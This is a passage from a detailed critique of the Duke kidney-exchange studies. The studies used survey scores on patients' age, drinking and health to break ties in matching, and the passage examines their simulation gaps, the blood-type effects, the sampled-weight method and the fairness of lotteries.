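For further detail, the 2018 paper cites the Ethics package in Dickerson's public code, and the 2020 article cites a package of the same name in Freedman's. The missing values may well be in that code, but the papers alone are not enough to reproduce the experiment.

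PrefLib, a website for preference data, describes Dickerson's code in *Kidney Exchange*. The code includes generators for artificial pools, several solvers and a simulator for pools that change over time. According to the description, UNOS did not use this code for its own exchange. The solvers are designed to be easy to use, which makes them less able to handle large pools. If the Duke group used them unchanged, that may have limited the size of its simulated pool.

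#### Cycles and chains

Freedman and colleagues do not report the limit on cycle length in their simulation, although it could affect the results. According to Freedman's thesis, raising the limit from two to three allows much larger matchings, but raising it further makes little difference.

The simulation may not have included chains. The description of the simulated day mentions only patient-donor pairs entering the pool, and Freedman's follow-up defines a matching as a set of cycles. The scoring formula also assigns one of the eight profiles to every patient, but the dummy patient of a non-directed donor has no age or drinking habits, and the papers do not give a score for dummies. This omission would not matter in a pool without non-directed donors. The evidence is not conclusive, since the equations in the 2018 and 2020 papers do allow for chains.

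If the simulation had no chains, it omitted a large part of real kidney exchange. Chains made up about two-thirds of the exchanges selected in the British run of February 2020. They also create ties, because a non-directed donor with type O blood could start a chain with any of several waiting patients.

#### How patients got their profiles

The papers do not explain how the simulator assigned profiles. All eight may have been equally common, or their frequencies may have come from figures on age, drinking and cancer among American patients. The choice affects how often the scores can break a tie, because they can't separate two patients with the same profile. If the eight profiles are equally common, two randomly chosen patients have different profiles 87.5% of the time. If 70% of patients share one profile, that figure is at most 51%.

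Profiles were probably independent of blood type, sensitization and the chance of leaving the pool. Freedman and colleagues expected equal-weight matching to match every profile at about the same rate, and it did. If the simulated 70-year-olds had been more sensitized than the 30-year-olds, or had left the pool sooner, equal-weight matching should have matched them at a lower rate.

In a real pool, a 70-year-old has had more time than a 30-year-old to become sensitized, and older and sicker patients are more likely to die or become too ill for surgery while they wait. A rule that favours healthy 30-year-olds could therefore also favour patients who are easier to match, and it would pass over patients who have less time to wait for another match. A simulator with independent profiles misses both effects.

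#### What "matched" means

The researchers' main measure is the proportion matched, defined as the share of pairs entering the pool that the algorithm later matched. They do not say whether a pair counts as matched when the algorithm selects it or only when the transplant succeeds. They also do not make clear whether pairs return to the pool after a failed match.

Suppose the simulated proportion matched is 60%. If this figure counts successful transplants, 60% of patients receive a kidney, but if it counts selections and failed pairs never return, only about 30% do. The absolute figures are therefore hard to interpret. Comparisons between algorithms are less affected, since both use the same measure.

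The success rate of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could apply to each transplant or to each cycle as a whole. If it applies to whole cycles, the three swaps and the two longer cycles in the earlier example both produce three transplants on average. If it applies to each transplant and one failure stops the cycle, the swaps produce twice as many as the longer cycles. Freedman's follow-up does not mention failed matches.

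### How often ties occur

Freedman and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for real data, because they see no obvious reason why a different mix of patients and donors would change the overall pattern. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, since a rule that breaks ties by score will, on average, help patients with high scores and disadvantage patients with low ones. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because it depends on how many ties there are and how many patients compete in each.

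#### Matching frequency

After the algorithm chooses a maximum-size matching each day, the remaining pairs cannot form a permitted cycle among themselves, or the algorithm would have added that cycle. Any cycle the next day must therefore include a new pair or one that has returned after a failed match. In a typical tie, a new pair could swap with any of several waiting pairs, so one waiting patient gets a kidney and the others stay in the pool. The survey asked about a similar choice.

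The British programme matches four times a year, which would mean 20 rounds in five years instead of 1,825. Many pairs arrive between rounds, so the algorithm can combine them in many more ways. Two maximum-size matchings may then differ by ten patients on each side, and choosing between them depends more on adding up scores in ways the survey didn't test. Each round would have more tied matchings, but there would be far fewer rounds, so it isn't obvious which schedule would give the scores more influence overall.

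#### Pool size

A larger pool usually means more candidates for the same kidney. Suppose that a new pair can swap with any of several waiting pairs, and that the eight profiles are equally common and independent of everything else. Equal-weight matching gives the place to a patient with profile 1 an average of 12.5% of the time, however many candidates there are. Score-based tie-breaking does so whenever at least one candidate has profile 1:

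| Number of candidates | Chance that the place goes to a patient with profile 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 74% |

A patient with profile 8 wins only when all the other candidates have profile 8 too. With two candidates, the winner has profile 8 1.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% under equal weights.

These figures describe a fresh pool. Patients with high scores would leave quickly while patients with low scores accumulated, so over time fewer than one in eight waiting patients would have profile 1. Even so, the more patients compete for a place, the more the scores matter. Without knowing the size of the simulated pool, or how quickly pairs arrived and left, we can't tell whether it had more or less competition than a real exchange.

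#### Sensitization

Sensitization has the opposite effect, because antibodies remove arrows from the compatibility graph. For example, ten waiting pairs might all be able to swap with a new pair if blood type were the only obstacle. If each waiting patient has an 80% chance of being able to accept the new donor's kidney, at least two almost always can, which creates a tie. If the chance is 10%, there is a tie only 26% of the time. Otherwise, either only one patient can accept the kidney and gets it regardless of age or drinking, or nobody can.

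Real pools contain many highly sensitized patients. Pairs with compatible blood types often enter an exchange only because the patient has antibodies against the donor, and hospitals may keep their easiest pairs out of the pool. A simulated pool based on the general population could easily have too many arrows between compatible donors and patients, and too many ties.

Dickerson's tools can represent some of this. According to PrefLib's *Kidney Data (00036)*, his public data sets assign each patient one of three levels of sensitization and record whether the patient is the donor's wife, because a pregnancy may have sensitized her to his markers. Freedman and colleagues may have used similar settings, but they do not mention sensitization when they describe their pool.

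Barkel and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Delorme and others on generating better artificial pools, as well as the ENCKEP simulator, which researchers have used to evaluate national and international programmes. *A Kidney Paired Donation Program Simulation* (Yue, Fu and colleagues, 2024) deals specifically with the OPTN's programme. Running the Duke scores in simulators like these, with different schedules and levels of sensitization, would show how much the results depend on the original pool.

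#### Other priorities

Real exchanges also break many ties by other criteria before a survey score could. The simulation applies the scores directly after the number of matches. If they came sixth, after the five British criteria, they would matter only when two matchings were equal on all five, including total points. The American point system also makes exact ties less common than if every transplant counted the same.

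An exchange could put the survey scores higher on its list, but they would then displace other criteria. Moving them above the British points, for example, would let a patient's drinking history override years of waiting. The simulations compare score-based tie-breaking with a baseline that has no other priorities, so they cannot measure what patients would lose from such a change.

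## Which patients gained and lost matches

Freedman and colleagues tested score-based tie-breaking in three experiments. The first compared it with equal-weight matching for each of the eight patient profiles. The second sorted the pairs by blood type to find out where the differences came from. The third replaced the scores with weights that were almost equal but kept the profiles in the same order.

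### Matches by profile

Equal-weight matching ignores profiles, so the researchers expected it to match all eight at about the same rate. They expected score-based tie-breaking to match profiles 1, 3 and 2 more often than equal-weight matching does, and profiles 7, 6 and 8 less often. They made no such prediction for profiles 5 and 4, which are in the middle of the ranking.

The results agreed with these predictions. Equal-weight matching found matches for about 62% of pairs, whatever the patient's profile. Score-based tie-breaking matched almost exactly the same share of pairs overall, but it matched patients with profile 1 nearly twice as often as those with profile 8.

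The paper shows the rates for each profile in box plots, without a table of figures or any statistical tests. When the researchers call a difference "substantial", they are describing the plots. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, because Freedman repeated the comparison in her follow-up, with 50 runs per algorithm, and they went the same way. She also reports results for the middle of the ranking, with profiles 1 to 3 gaining matches and profiles 4 to 8 losing them.

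The three profiles that gained matches are all 30-year-olds. The profiles that lost matches are all four types of 70-year-old and the 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. Profile 5, the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, lost matches even though survey respondents chose this patient in 56% of comparisons.

Profile 5 can win most comparisons and still lose matches because a tie often has more than two candidates. A patient with profile 5 gets the place only if none of the other candidates has profile 1, 3 or 2. If the eight profiles are again equally common, equal-weight matching gives each profile 12.5% of the places. Under score-based tie-breaking, profile 5 gets 14% of the places with two candidates, 12% with three and only 6% with five. These figures leave out the possibility that a patient who loses one tie may win a later one.

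Freedman also reports that score-based tie-breaking "almost always" matched patients with profile 1. This and the earlier result allow a rough estimate of the gains and losses. If "almost always" means about 95%, then "nearly twice as often" implies that about 50% of patients with profile 8 were matched. Profile 1 would have gained about 33 percentage points and profile 8 lost about 12.

If the profiles were equally common and profile 8 did worst, the five losing profiles lost at most 60 points in total. With the overall rate unchanged, the three winning profiles must have gained the same amount. Profile 1 gained about 33 points, leaving at most 27 for profiles 2 and 3 together. On these assumptions, one profile gained a lot, two gained less and five had moderate losses.

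### Underdemanded pairs

The second experiment recorded the blood types of each patient and donor. Freedman and colleagues sorted the pairs into four classes, which they took from earlier research on large exchanges:

- **Underdemanded** pairs have a type O patient, a type AB donor or both.
- **Overdemanded** pairs have a type AB patient, a type O donor or both.
- **Self-demanded** pairs have a patient and donor of the same type.
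- **Reciprocally demanded** pairs have one person of type A and one of type B.

An underdemanded pair needs a kidney that is hard to find, offers one that few patients can accept, or both. An overdemanded pair is in the opposite position.

The researchers say that they partitioned the pairs, which means that each pair belongs to exactly one class. The definitions as printed do not do this. A pair with a type O patient and a type O donor fits three of the four classes, and so does a pair with two type AB people:

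| Patient | Type O donor | Type A donor | Type B donor | Type AB donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | under-, over- and self-demanded | underdemanded | underdemanded | underdemanded |
| A | overdemanded | self-demanded | reciprocally demanded | underdemanded |
| B | overdemanded | reciprocally demanded | self-demanded | underdemanded |
| AB | overdemanded | overdemanded | overdemanded | under-, over- and self-demanded |

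It makes sense to count both as self-demanded. An O-O pair takes one type O kidney from the pool and gives one back, so it doesn't add to the shortage. The simulation may well have counted them this way, but the paper doesn't say so. If it counted O-O pairs as underdemanded instead, that class would include patients who aren't short of suitable donors, and its results would probably understate the effect on those who are.

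Freedman and colleagues predicted that the scores would mainly affect underdemanded pairs, helping those with high scores at the expense of those with low scores. They expected little change in the other classes, reasoning that matching opportunities are scarce only for underdemanded pairs.

The simulations confirmed this. Among underdemanded pairs, score-based tie-breaking matched patients with high scores substantially more often than equal-weight matching did, and those with low scores substantially less often. The two algorithms matched the other three classes at roughly equal rates. The researchers found similar results for these three classes and combined them in one plot. Each box in the plot represents 60 results, presumably 20 runs for each class. If so, a small class counts as much in the plot as a large one.

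#### How scarcity produces the effect

Type O patients can only receive kidneys from type O donors. In a pool without non-directed donors, an exchange that matches 12 type O donors can therefore match at most 12 type O patients. Using the scores to break ties can change which type O patients are matched, but it cannot raise that limit.

In a hypothetical exchange, 32 pairs have a type O patient and a type A donor, four for each profile. Another 12 pairs have a type A patient and a type O donor, and nobody has antibodies that would prevent a transplant. Each of the 12 can swap with any of the 32, so the exchange can make at most 12 swaps, matching 24 patients.

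All 12 type A patients get a kidney, even a 70-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer, because their own donors offer kidneys that so many other patients need. Among the type O patients, 12 get a kidney and 20 do not. If equal-weight matching picks the 12 at random, it picks an average of 1.5 patients with each profile. Score-based tie-breaking picks all the type O patients with profiles 1, 3 and 2 and nobody else.

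The simulation's results were less extreme because pairs arrived over five years. On a day when a type O donor joins the pool, the only patient who can use the kidney may have profile 6. Patients with profiles 1, 3 and 2 may also have left the pool already, which gives the others a better chance of a match.

Similarly, only type AB patients can accept kidneys from type AB donors, so pairs with a type AB donor compete for a small number of type AB patients.

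#### Pairs that are easier to match

The other classes also have ties, but a patient who loses one usually gets another chance. In the earlier pool, for example, the pairs P, Q and R are all reciprocally demanded. If P swaps with Q, R has to wait for another pair like P to arrive. The scores made little difference to such pairs in the second experiment, so the example is a poor guide to who is affected in the long run.

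The priorities may still have affected how long easier-to-match patients waited. A match after two years and a match after two days count equally toward the proportion matched. An overdemanded patient with profile 8 might lose several ties before getting a kidney and still count as matched. Freedman and colleagues do not report waiting times, so their result for the easier classes shows only that these patients were about as likely to be matched eventually with the priorities as without them.

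#### The size of the effect

The overall match rates for each profile understate how much the scores matter to underdemanded patients, because they include many patients who would get a match under either rule. If, hypothetically, half the pairs in the pool were underdemanded and the other half were unaffected, a 12-point fall in profile 8's overall match rate would mean a 24-point fall for its underdemanded patients.

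Two patients with the same age, health and drinking history can therefore have very different chances of being matched. At age 70, a low score only slightly reduces the chance for a type A patient with a type O donor, but it could greatly reduce the chance for a type O patient with a type A donor. Survey respondents did not choose this difference, because they never saw a donor's blood type.

### Near-equal weights in the same order

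Freedman and colleagues thought the ideal weights should rise with the scores, but not necessarily in proportion to them, because the scores do not measure how much each patient matters. They therefore tested how much the gaps between the weights matter.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave profile 1 a weight of 1 and subtracted 0.001 for each step down the ranking, so profile 3 got 0.999, profile 2 got 0.998, and the weights fell to 0.993 for profile 8. They expected these weights to produce nearly the same matches as the original scores, because they thought the order of the profiles would account for most of the effect.

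The researchers compared the results for underdemanded pairs, where a difference would be easiest to see. They found very little difference and attributed it to chance variation between the simulated pools. They also tried other weights in the same order and got similar results, though the paper does not list those weights. Freedman and colleagues summarized this as "Order matters; differences don't" on a poster about the study.

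#### When the order is not enough

The order of the profile weights is enough to settle a tie between two individual patients. If profile 3 has a higher weight than profile 2, the patient with profile 3 gets the match, whether the weights differ by 0.001 or 0.133.

With two patients on each side, the size of the gaps can change the result. Suppose a new pair N joins the pool and can form a cycle of three in two ways. One includes a patient with profile 1 and a patient with profile 8, and the other includes two patients with profile 3. Both cycles have three transplants, and N's patient gets a kidney either way. The choice depends on the weights of the other two patients:

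| Patients matched with N | Total with original scores | Total with near-equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles 1 and 8 | 1 + 0.003 = **1.003** | 1 + 0.993 = 1.993 |
| Profiles 3 and 3 | 0.236 + 0.236 = 0.472 | 0.999 + 0.999 = **1.998** |

The original scores favour the first cycle by a wide margin because profile 1's score is so high. The near-equal weights favour the second because profile 1 is only one place above profile 3 in the ranking, while profile 8 is six places below it. Both sets of weights rank the profiles in the same order and lead to the same number of matches, but for different patients.

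The order of the profiles alone settles some choices between groups. The patients in each group can be ranked from best to worst and compared position by position. If one group is at least as good at every position and better in at least one, any weights that follow the order will choose it. For example, profiles 1 and 5 beat profiles 3 and 4, since 1 ranks above 3 and 5 ranks above 4. The order doesn't settle the choice between a group with profiles 1 and 8 and a group with two profile 3 patients, because 1 ranks above 3 but 8 ranks below it.

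If all eight profiles are equally common and two random patients compete with two others, the order settles about four in five of these choices. This share falls as the groups get larger. With ten patients on each side, all with different profiles, it would be less than one in five.

The third result is therefore an empirical finding about the simulated pool, and it suggests that most ties were between two individual patients. Daily matching makes this likely. With less frequent matching, more ties would be between groups of patients, and the gaps between the weights could matter more.

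#### A limit of two pairs

However, if the simulator allowed only two-way swaps, the third result was certain in advance, apart from chance differences in the pools. A theorem in graph theory implies that, with only two-way swaps, any two sets of weights that rank patient profiles in the same order will produce the same number of matches for each profile in a given pool, as long as every matching must include as many patients as possible.

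The earlier example shows why. Suppose one maximum-size matching includes patients with profiles 1 and 8, and another replaces them with two patients with profile 3. If the exchange uses only two-way swaps, a third maximum-size matching must exist that includes the profile 1 patient and one of the profile 3 patients. Both sets of weights rank this matching above the other two, so the choice among the three is the same under either set.

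A cycle of three can remove this option by tying two patients together. N's cycle includes either both profile 1 and profile 8 or neither. Freedman and colleagues do not report the simulation's limit on cycle length. If it was three or more, they learned something about how often such conflicts occur. If it was two, the experiment could only confirm the theorem.

#### The role of the constraint

The gaps between the weights matter so little partly because the algorithm must match the maximum number of patients. Without that constraint, the algorithm using the original scores would choose one patient with profile 1 over two with profile 3, because the total weights are 1 and 0.472. With the near-equal weights, it would choose the two patients, whose total weight is 1.998 against 1. It would never give up a transplant under the near-equal weights in any pool where the largest matching has 142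 patients or fewer, because the gaps are too small to make up for losing one. The poster's slogan therefore applies to weights that only break ties. An exchange that let the weights reduce the number of transplants would have to decide how large the gaps should be.

The tie-breaking rule also discards most of the survey's information about how large each majority was. The scores predict that about 70% of people would choose profile 3 over profile 2. When patients with these two profiles tie, the rule always chooses profile 3, just as it would if all 289 respondents had chosen it.

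The exact method of calculating the scores matters less. Once correctly ordered, the attribute-based scores give the same ranking as the direct scores, so they would probably have led to nearly the same matches. The printed column is in the wrong order and would not have led to similar matches.

### Later accounts of the blood-type result

Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that underdemanded pairs' chances of being matched "rise or drop significantly depending on their tiebreaking weights". One later paper reports only the rise, and another reports only the drop.

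Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, describe a "significant positive impact" on patients and donors, particularly those with less common combinations of blood types. They see this as a sign that such methods could make kidney exchange much fairer. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-authored both papers.

Describing underdemanded pairs as "less common" is also misleading. A type O patient with a type A donor is hard to match because the pool has too few type O donors for the number of such pairs. Freedman and colleagues note that patients with hard-to-match blood types can make up a disproportionate share of an exchange pool. Pairs with a type AB patient and a type O donor are much rarer but overdemanded, and the scores made little difference to overdemanded pairs.

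Barkel and colleagues make the opposite mistake in their 2025 literature survey. They write that underdemanded pairs "would be negatively impacted the most", while many other pairs' chances would stay the same. They are right about the other pairs, but their claim about underdemanded pairs is true only of those whose patients have low scores. They also say that the scores came from an exchange's stakeholders, but the respondents were online workers.

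The match rate for underdemanded pairs as a whole must have stayed roughly the same, because both algorithms matched about 61.7% of all pairs and differed little in their match rates for the other three classes. Among underdemanded patients, the scores raised the chance of a kidney for those with profile 1 and lowered it for those with profile 8.

The original study's summaries may have contributed to the confusion. The poster calls underdemanded pairs "most impacted", and the article's discussion section says they would be "significantly impacted". Neither phrase specifies whether the effect is good or bad, so a reader who saw only these summaries could assume either for the whole class.

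## Drawing weights from the spread of people's values

Score-based tie-breaking can turn a modest majority into absolute priority. The scores predict that people choosing between a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (profile 2) and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks (profile 5) will pick profile 2 in 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of comparisons. Freedman's thesis reports a similar survey result, with 180 choices for profile 2 and 109 for profile 5. But if a new pair can swap with either patient's pair, the rule picks profile 2 every time, and the minority preference for profile 5 has no effect.

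An election also gives the whole office to a candidate with 60% of the vote. But an exchange faces the same kind of tie repeatedly, so it could let profile 2 win about 60 of the 100 and profile 5 about 40. Freedman proposed something similar in her 2020 follow-up, which replaces the fixed scores with random weights based on how much people's values vary. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem in training chatbots on human ratings, which compresses many people's preferences into one score.

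Freedman illustrates the disagreement with profiles 1 and 2, but only 11 of the 289 respondents preferred profile 2. In 19 of the 28 comparisons, one patient was better on at least one attribute and worse on none, and at least 88% of respondents chose that patient. In the other nine, each patient had some advantage, and in six of those, more than 30% of respondents chose the less popular patient. All six compared a heavy drinker with a light drinker. Respondents mostly agreed on what counts in a patient's favour, but they disagreed about how much drinking should count against someone.

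### Estimating how values vary

Freedman uses the Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes (BLP) model, which three economists introduced in a 1995 study of car prices. It assumes that consumers care about a product's features to different degrees, and it estimates how those degrees vary across the population. In Freedman's version, the consumers are members of the public and the products are patients. The value that a person places on giving a kidney to patient v is:

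> U(v) = β₁a + β₂d + β₃h + ε

Here a is 1 if the patient is 30 and 0 if 70, d is 1 for a light drinker and 0 for a heavy one, and h is 1 for a patient with no other major illness and 0 for one with cancer in remission. The three coefficients, together called β, measure how much the person cares about each attribute. The error term ε covers whatever the attributes don't explain.

Each person has their own β, and the model assumes these βs follow a normal distribution, N(μ, Σ). The three numbers in μ are the averages. Σ describes how widely each value in β varies across people and whether the values vary together, for example whether people who care a lot about drinking tend to care less about age.

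If we knew a person's β, the chance that they would choose profile i over profile j would be:

> P(i over j) = exp(V_i) / (exp(V_i) + exp(V_j))

V_i is the value of profile i without the error term. Setting p_i = exp(V_i) gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so in effect each person has a separate set of scores.

Nobody knows a respondent's β, so the method averages over all the possibilities. For respondent k, it calculates:

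> L_k(μ, Σ) = E[ Π P(k's choice) ]

The product Π runs over the 28 comparisons, and E is the average over values of β drawn from N(μ, Σ). The fitted μ and Σ maximize the average of log L_k across all 289 respondents. Averages like E usually have no exact formula, and McFadden and Train describe how to approximate them by simulation.

Because a single β must account for all 28 of a person's answers, this method can detect patterns that are lost when answers are pooled. For example, choosing between profiles 2 and 5 means weighing youth against light drinking, and so does choosing between profiles 4 and 7, who both have cancer in remission. Suppose 60% of respondents favour youth in each comparison. If every respondent had a 60% chance of favouring youth each time, independently of their other answer, 52% would favour the same side both times (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% always favoured youth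 and 40% always favoured light drinking, every respondent would favour the same side both times. The totals are the same in both cases, but only in the second do people differ consistently, which would lead to a larger estimated spread.

*Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP* (Conlon and Gortmaker, 2020) describes the usual BLP method, which works from market shares and has to account for companies setting prices in response to demand. Kidney patients have no prices, and Freedman has each person's choices, so the method reduces to a simpler model, a mixed logit. Her paper describes the errors as following a "type-II" extreme value distribution, but Conlon and Gortmaker derive the exponential formula from type I, so this is probably a slip.

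McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the option they value most, given a rich enough description of the options. Freedman's version has only three attributes and adds up their effects. Adding seems reasonable here because the way respondents traded off two attributes barely changed with the third. They chose a young heavy drinker over an older light drinker by 180 to 109 when both patients were healthy and by 183 to 106 when both had had cancer. They chose a young patient who had had cancer over an older healthy one by 230 to 59 when both drank lightly and by 222 to 67 when both drank heavily.

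The paper does not give the fitted values of μ and Σ, so readers can't calculate how often the model would put profile 2 above profile 5. Without the error term, the model does this whenever β₁ is larger than β₂. If β₁ − β₂ had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures), that would happen in 60% of draws.

### From a draw to a match

Whenever a new pair u joins the pool, the simulator draws a fresh β from the fitted distribution. It uses this β to score all eight profiles, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and puts them on the arrows from u's donor in place of the fixed scores. The algorithm then solves:

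> maximize Σ w_c x_c, where w_c is the sum of the sampled weights on the arrows in c

The constraints are the same as before, so an unusual draw can't reduce the number of matches in a round.

This example uses an invented draw of β₁ = 1.0 for age, β₂ = 2.0 for drinking and β₃ = 0.5 for health. It leaves out the errors and assumes that rescaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1.

| Profile | Raw score | Rescaled weight | Rank |
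|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.57 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.00 | 8 |

Suppose this draw belongs to pair P, which can swap with either Q or R. P's patient has profile 1, Q's has profile 2 and R's has profile 5. If the draws for Q and R both give profile 1 a weight of 1, the swap with Q totals 0.43 + 1 = 1.43 and the swap with R totals 0.71 + 1 = 1.71. The algorithm therefore picks R, whereas it would pick Q using the fixed scores.

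The follow-up gives each donor the values of an imaginary member of the public. Freedman points out that the draw attached to P does not represent the opinion of P's donor. This avoids letting members of the pool define their own allocation policies, which she had called "clearly" problematic in her thesis.

However, attaching a separate draw to each donor has an odd side effect. Suppose P's patient has profile 3 instead, and Q's draw gives profile 3 a weight of 0.86 while R's draw gives it 0.43. The swap with Q now totals 0.43 + 0.86 = 1.29, and the swap with R totals 0.71 + 0.43 = 1.14. The swap with Q is therefore chosen, even though P's draw gives R's patient a higher weight than Q's patient. R's patient loses out because R's draw gives P's patient a lower weight than Q's draw does, although P's patient gets a kidney either way.

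With separate draws, the chance that profile 2 beats profile 5 depends partly on judgments about a third patient, so it may not match the survey's 60%. Fixed scores avoid this problem because P's patient adds the same amount to both totals. A single draw for the whole pool in each round would also avoid it.

### The 2020 experiment

Freedman compared equal-weight matching, score-based tie-breaking and sampled-weight tie-breaking, with 50 five-year runs of each.

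Freedman introduced a measure called the average rank. The rank of a transplant from u's donor to v's patient is the position of v's profile in the order given by u's draw. In the invented draw above, a kidney from P's donor to a patient with profile 5 has rank 3. A rank of 1 is the best and 8 is the worst. She averaged the ranks within each matching, and then across the matchings in a run.

| Algorithm | Median of the average ranks | Patients matched |
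|---|---|---|
| Sampled-weight tie-breaking | 3.24 | about 62% |
| Score-based tie-breaking | 3.66 | about 62% |
| Equal-weight matching | 4.06 | about 62% |

Sampling improved the average rank by 0.82 places over equal weights, about twice the improvement from the fixed scores. Even with sampled weights, the typical transplant ranks around third, because the algorithm uses the weights only to choose among maximum-size matchings.

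Equal-weight matching produced an average rank of 4.06, which suggests that popular profiles were more common than unpopular ones in the simulated pool. If all eight profiles were equally common, an algorithm that ignored them should produce an average rank of about 4.5, the midpoint between 1 and 8. The difference may be because the simulator took the profiles' frequencies from population data.

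For each profile, the share of patients matched under sampled weights lay between the shares under equal weights and fixed scores. Sampled weights still favored patients with popular profiles, but less than fixed scores did. Patients with profile 1 were no longer almost certain to be matched, because some draws rank other profiles above theirs. Freedman shows these shares only in a plot.

### Whether sampling satisfies preferences better

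Freedman concludes that her algorithm "better satisfies survey participant preferences". But the average rank is calculated from the same draws that her algorithm uses to choose matches. The other two algorithms choose matches without those draws, so the comparison favours sampled weights from the start.

Sampled weights would do well on this measure even if the draws had nothing to do with human values. If each donor's draw were a random shuffle of the eight profiles, equal weights and fixed scores would both produce an average rank of about 4.5. An algorithm that followed the shuffled order when choosing between two patients with different profiles would average 3.

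Freedman argues for average rank on the grounds that using the proportion matched means falsely assuming that everyone is more satisfied when patients with high scores get more matches. A respondent who thinks light drinkers should come first is no more satisfied when a heavy-drinking 30-year-old is matched ahead of a sober 70-year-old. Average rank reflects the whole distribution of values, and Freedman regards it as a proxy for how far individuals' values are fulfilled.

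She is right that the proportion matched describes what happens to patients and is only weak evidence of whether people approve. But her measure compares each transplant with the values of only one imaginary person, and those values helped to select the transplant. It would be better to ask whether someone else from the same population would agree with the choice.

With a 60-40 split between profiles 2 and 5, the answer is easy to calculate. Assume that the sampled rule follows a single draw in each tie:

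| Rule | Ties that profile 2 wins | Agreement with the draw | Agreement with a new respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed scores | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Sampled weights | 60% | 100% | 52% |

The last figure is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Sampled weights always match the draw that produced them, but they agree with a new respondent less often than the fixed scores do. Always following the majority maximizes agreement because any other choice agrees with fewer people.

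The same applies to average rank. Respondents chose profile 2 in 63.2% of its seven comparisons, so on average they put about 2.6 other profiles above it (7 × 0.368). Its average rank is therefore 3.6, compared with 4.1 for profile 5. When two patients tie, the fixed scores always pick the one with the better average rank, because they follow the order of these choice rates, so no lottery can improve on that for a new respondent.

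A fair test could check the models against respondents whose answers were not used to fit them. Researchers might fit both models to 200 of the 289 people, run the simulations, and record every tie between two patients. The other 89 people judged all 28 pairs, so their answers would show how many agreed with each decision. The researchers could also use each of these people's first 20 answers to predict their last eight. If the BLP model predicted those answers better than a single set of scores did, that would be good evidence that the differences it finds between people are real.

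Some of Freedman's results avoid the circularity. The fixed scores improved the average rank from 4.06 to 3.66 without using the draws, so the majority's ranking fits most of the sampled values fairly well, though both come from the same survey. The further improvement to 3.24 roughly indicates how much the draws differ from that ranking.

### Fairness to respondents and to patients

Even if sampling satisfies fewer people in each tie, it could still be fairer. Economists use the term "random dictatorship" for a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends it because everyone has a chance of having their preferences respected, whereas an ordinary dictatorship ignores all but one person. If the group repeats the draw many times, everybody eventually gets a turn. This suits an exchange,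 which breaks many ties. But the fixed scores combine the answers of all 289 respondents, so comparing them to an ordinary dictatorship makes them look worse than they are.

A random dictatorship also gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, a property that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls strategyproofness. A person's answers matter only if the draw picks that person, and in that case honest answers produce the result they want. Freedman's rule draws from a fitted distribution instead of picking respondents, so it doesn't automatically have this property. Exaggerated answers could shift the distribution's average and affect every draw.

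The same 2026 paper also argues that when people's preferences differ widely, random dictatorship can carry out the weak preferences of a majority while greatly harming a minority. Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer profile 2 and 40% feel strongly that profile 5 should come first. The lottery still gives profile 2 about 60% of the ties. Freedman's rescaling also removes differences in strength, so a draw of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 produces the same weights as one of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. The fixed scores share this weakness.

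These arguments concern fairness to the people whose values the exchange uses, but patients might want something different. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a lottery can respect people's claims to a scarce good by giving each a chance, even though some will receive nothing. Sampled weights give the 70-year-old with profile 5 a chance against the 30-year-old with profile 2, whereas under fixed scores the 70-year-old always loses a direct tie between them.

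But the size of that chance depends on how many people hold values that favour the patient. If the two patients have equally strong claims, Broome's argument supports equal chances, which a coin toss would provide. If one claim is stronger, the odds should reflect how much stronger it is, and a 60-40 split in a survey doesn't measure that.

Sampling can also favour patients for reasons that hardly anyone would defend. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so some draws have a negative β₃ and rank a patient who has had cancer above an otherwise identical healthy one. With a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures), about 12% of draws would do this. Freedman treats unusual draws as part of respecting people's differences, but some may reflect careless clicks or the shape of the normal curve. She suggests that future methods let experts correct or moderate the results.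 Experts could, for instance, reject draws with a negative β₃.

Lotteries can also be hard to accept when the stakes are high. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) acknowledges this for major political elections, but it also quotes the economist Richard Zeckhauser's 1969 warning that refusing lotteries can lead to inequitable results. The paper notes that a random dictatorship leaves the result to chance in almost all elections. In the kidney survey, that would include comparisons in which more than 90% of respondents agreed.

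Freedman and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper that people need comprehensible reasons for controversial decisions. They also mentioned that disagreement could be handled by modeling each person's judgments and making each decision by a vote among the models. In a 60-40 tie, voting would give profile 2 the kidney every time, as the fixed scores do, but the exchange could tell the other patient that most people would have made the same choice. With sampled weights, it would have to tell some patients that they lost because of a random draw, even though most respondents would have chosen them.

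## What priorities cost in transplants

Favouring some patients can reduce the number of transplants in one round of matching or over several years. Score-based tie-breaking can't reduce the number of planned matches in a round, because it only chooses among maximum-size matchings. Freedman and colleagues looked for a long-run loss in five-year simulations and found none. They did not test letting high scores outweigh a larger number of patients, which could lose far more transplants.

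### Matches over five simulated years

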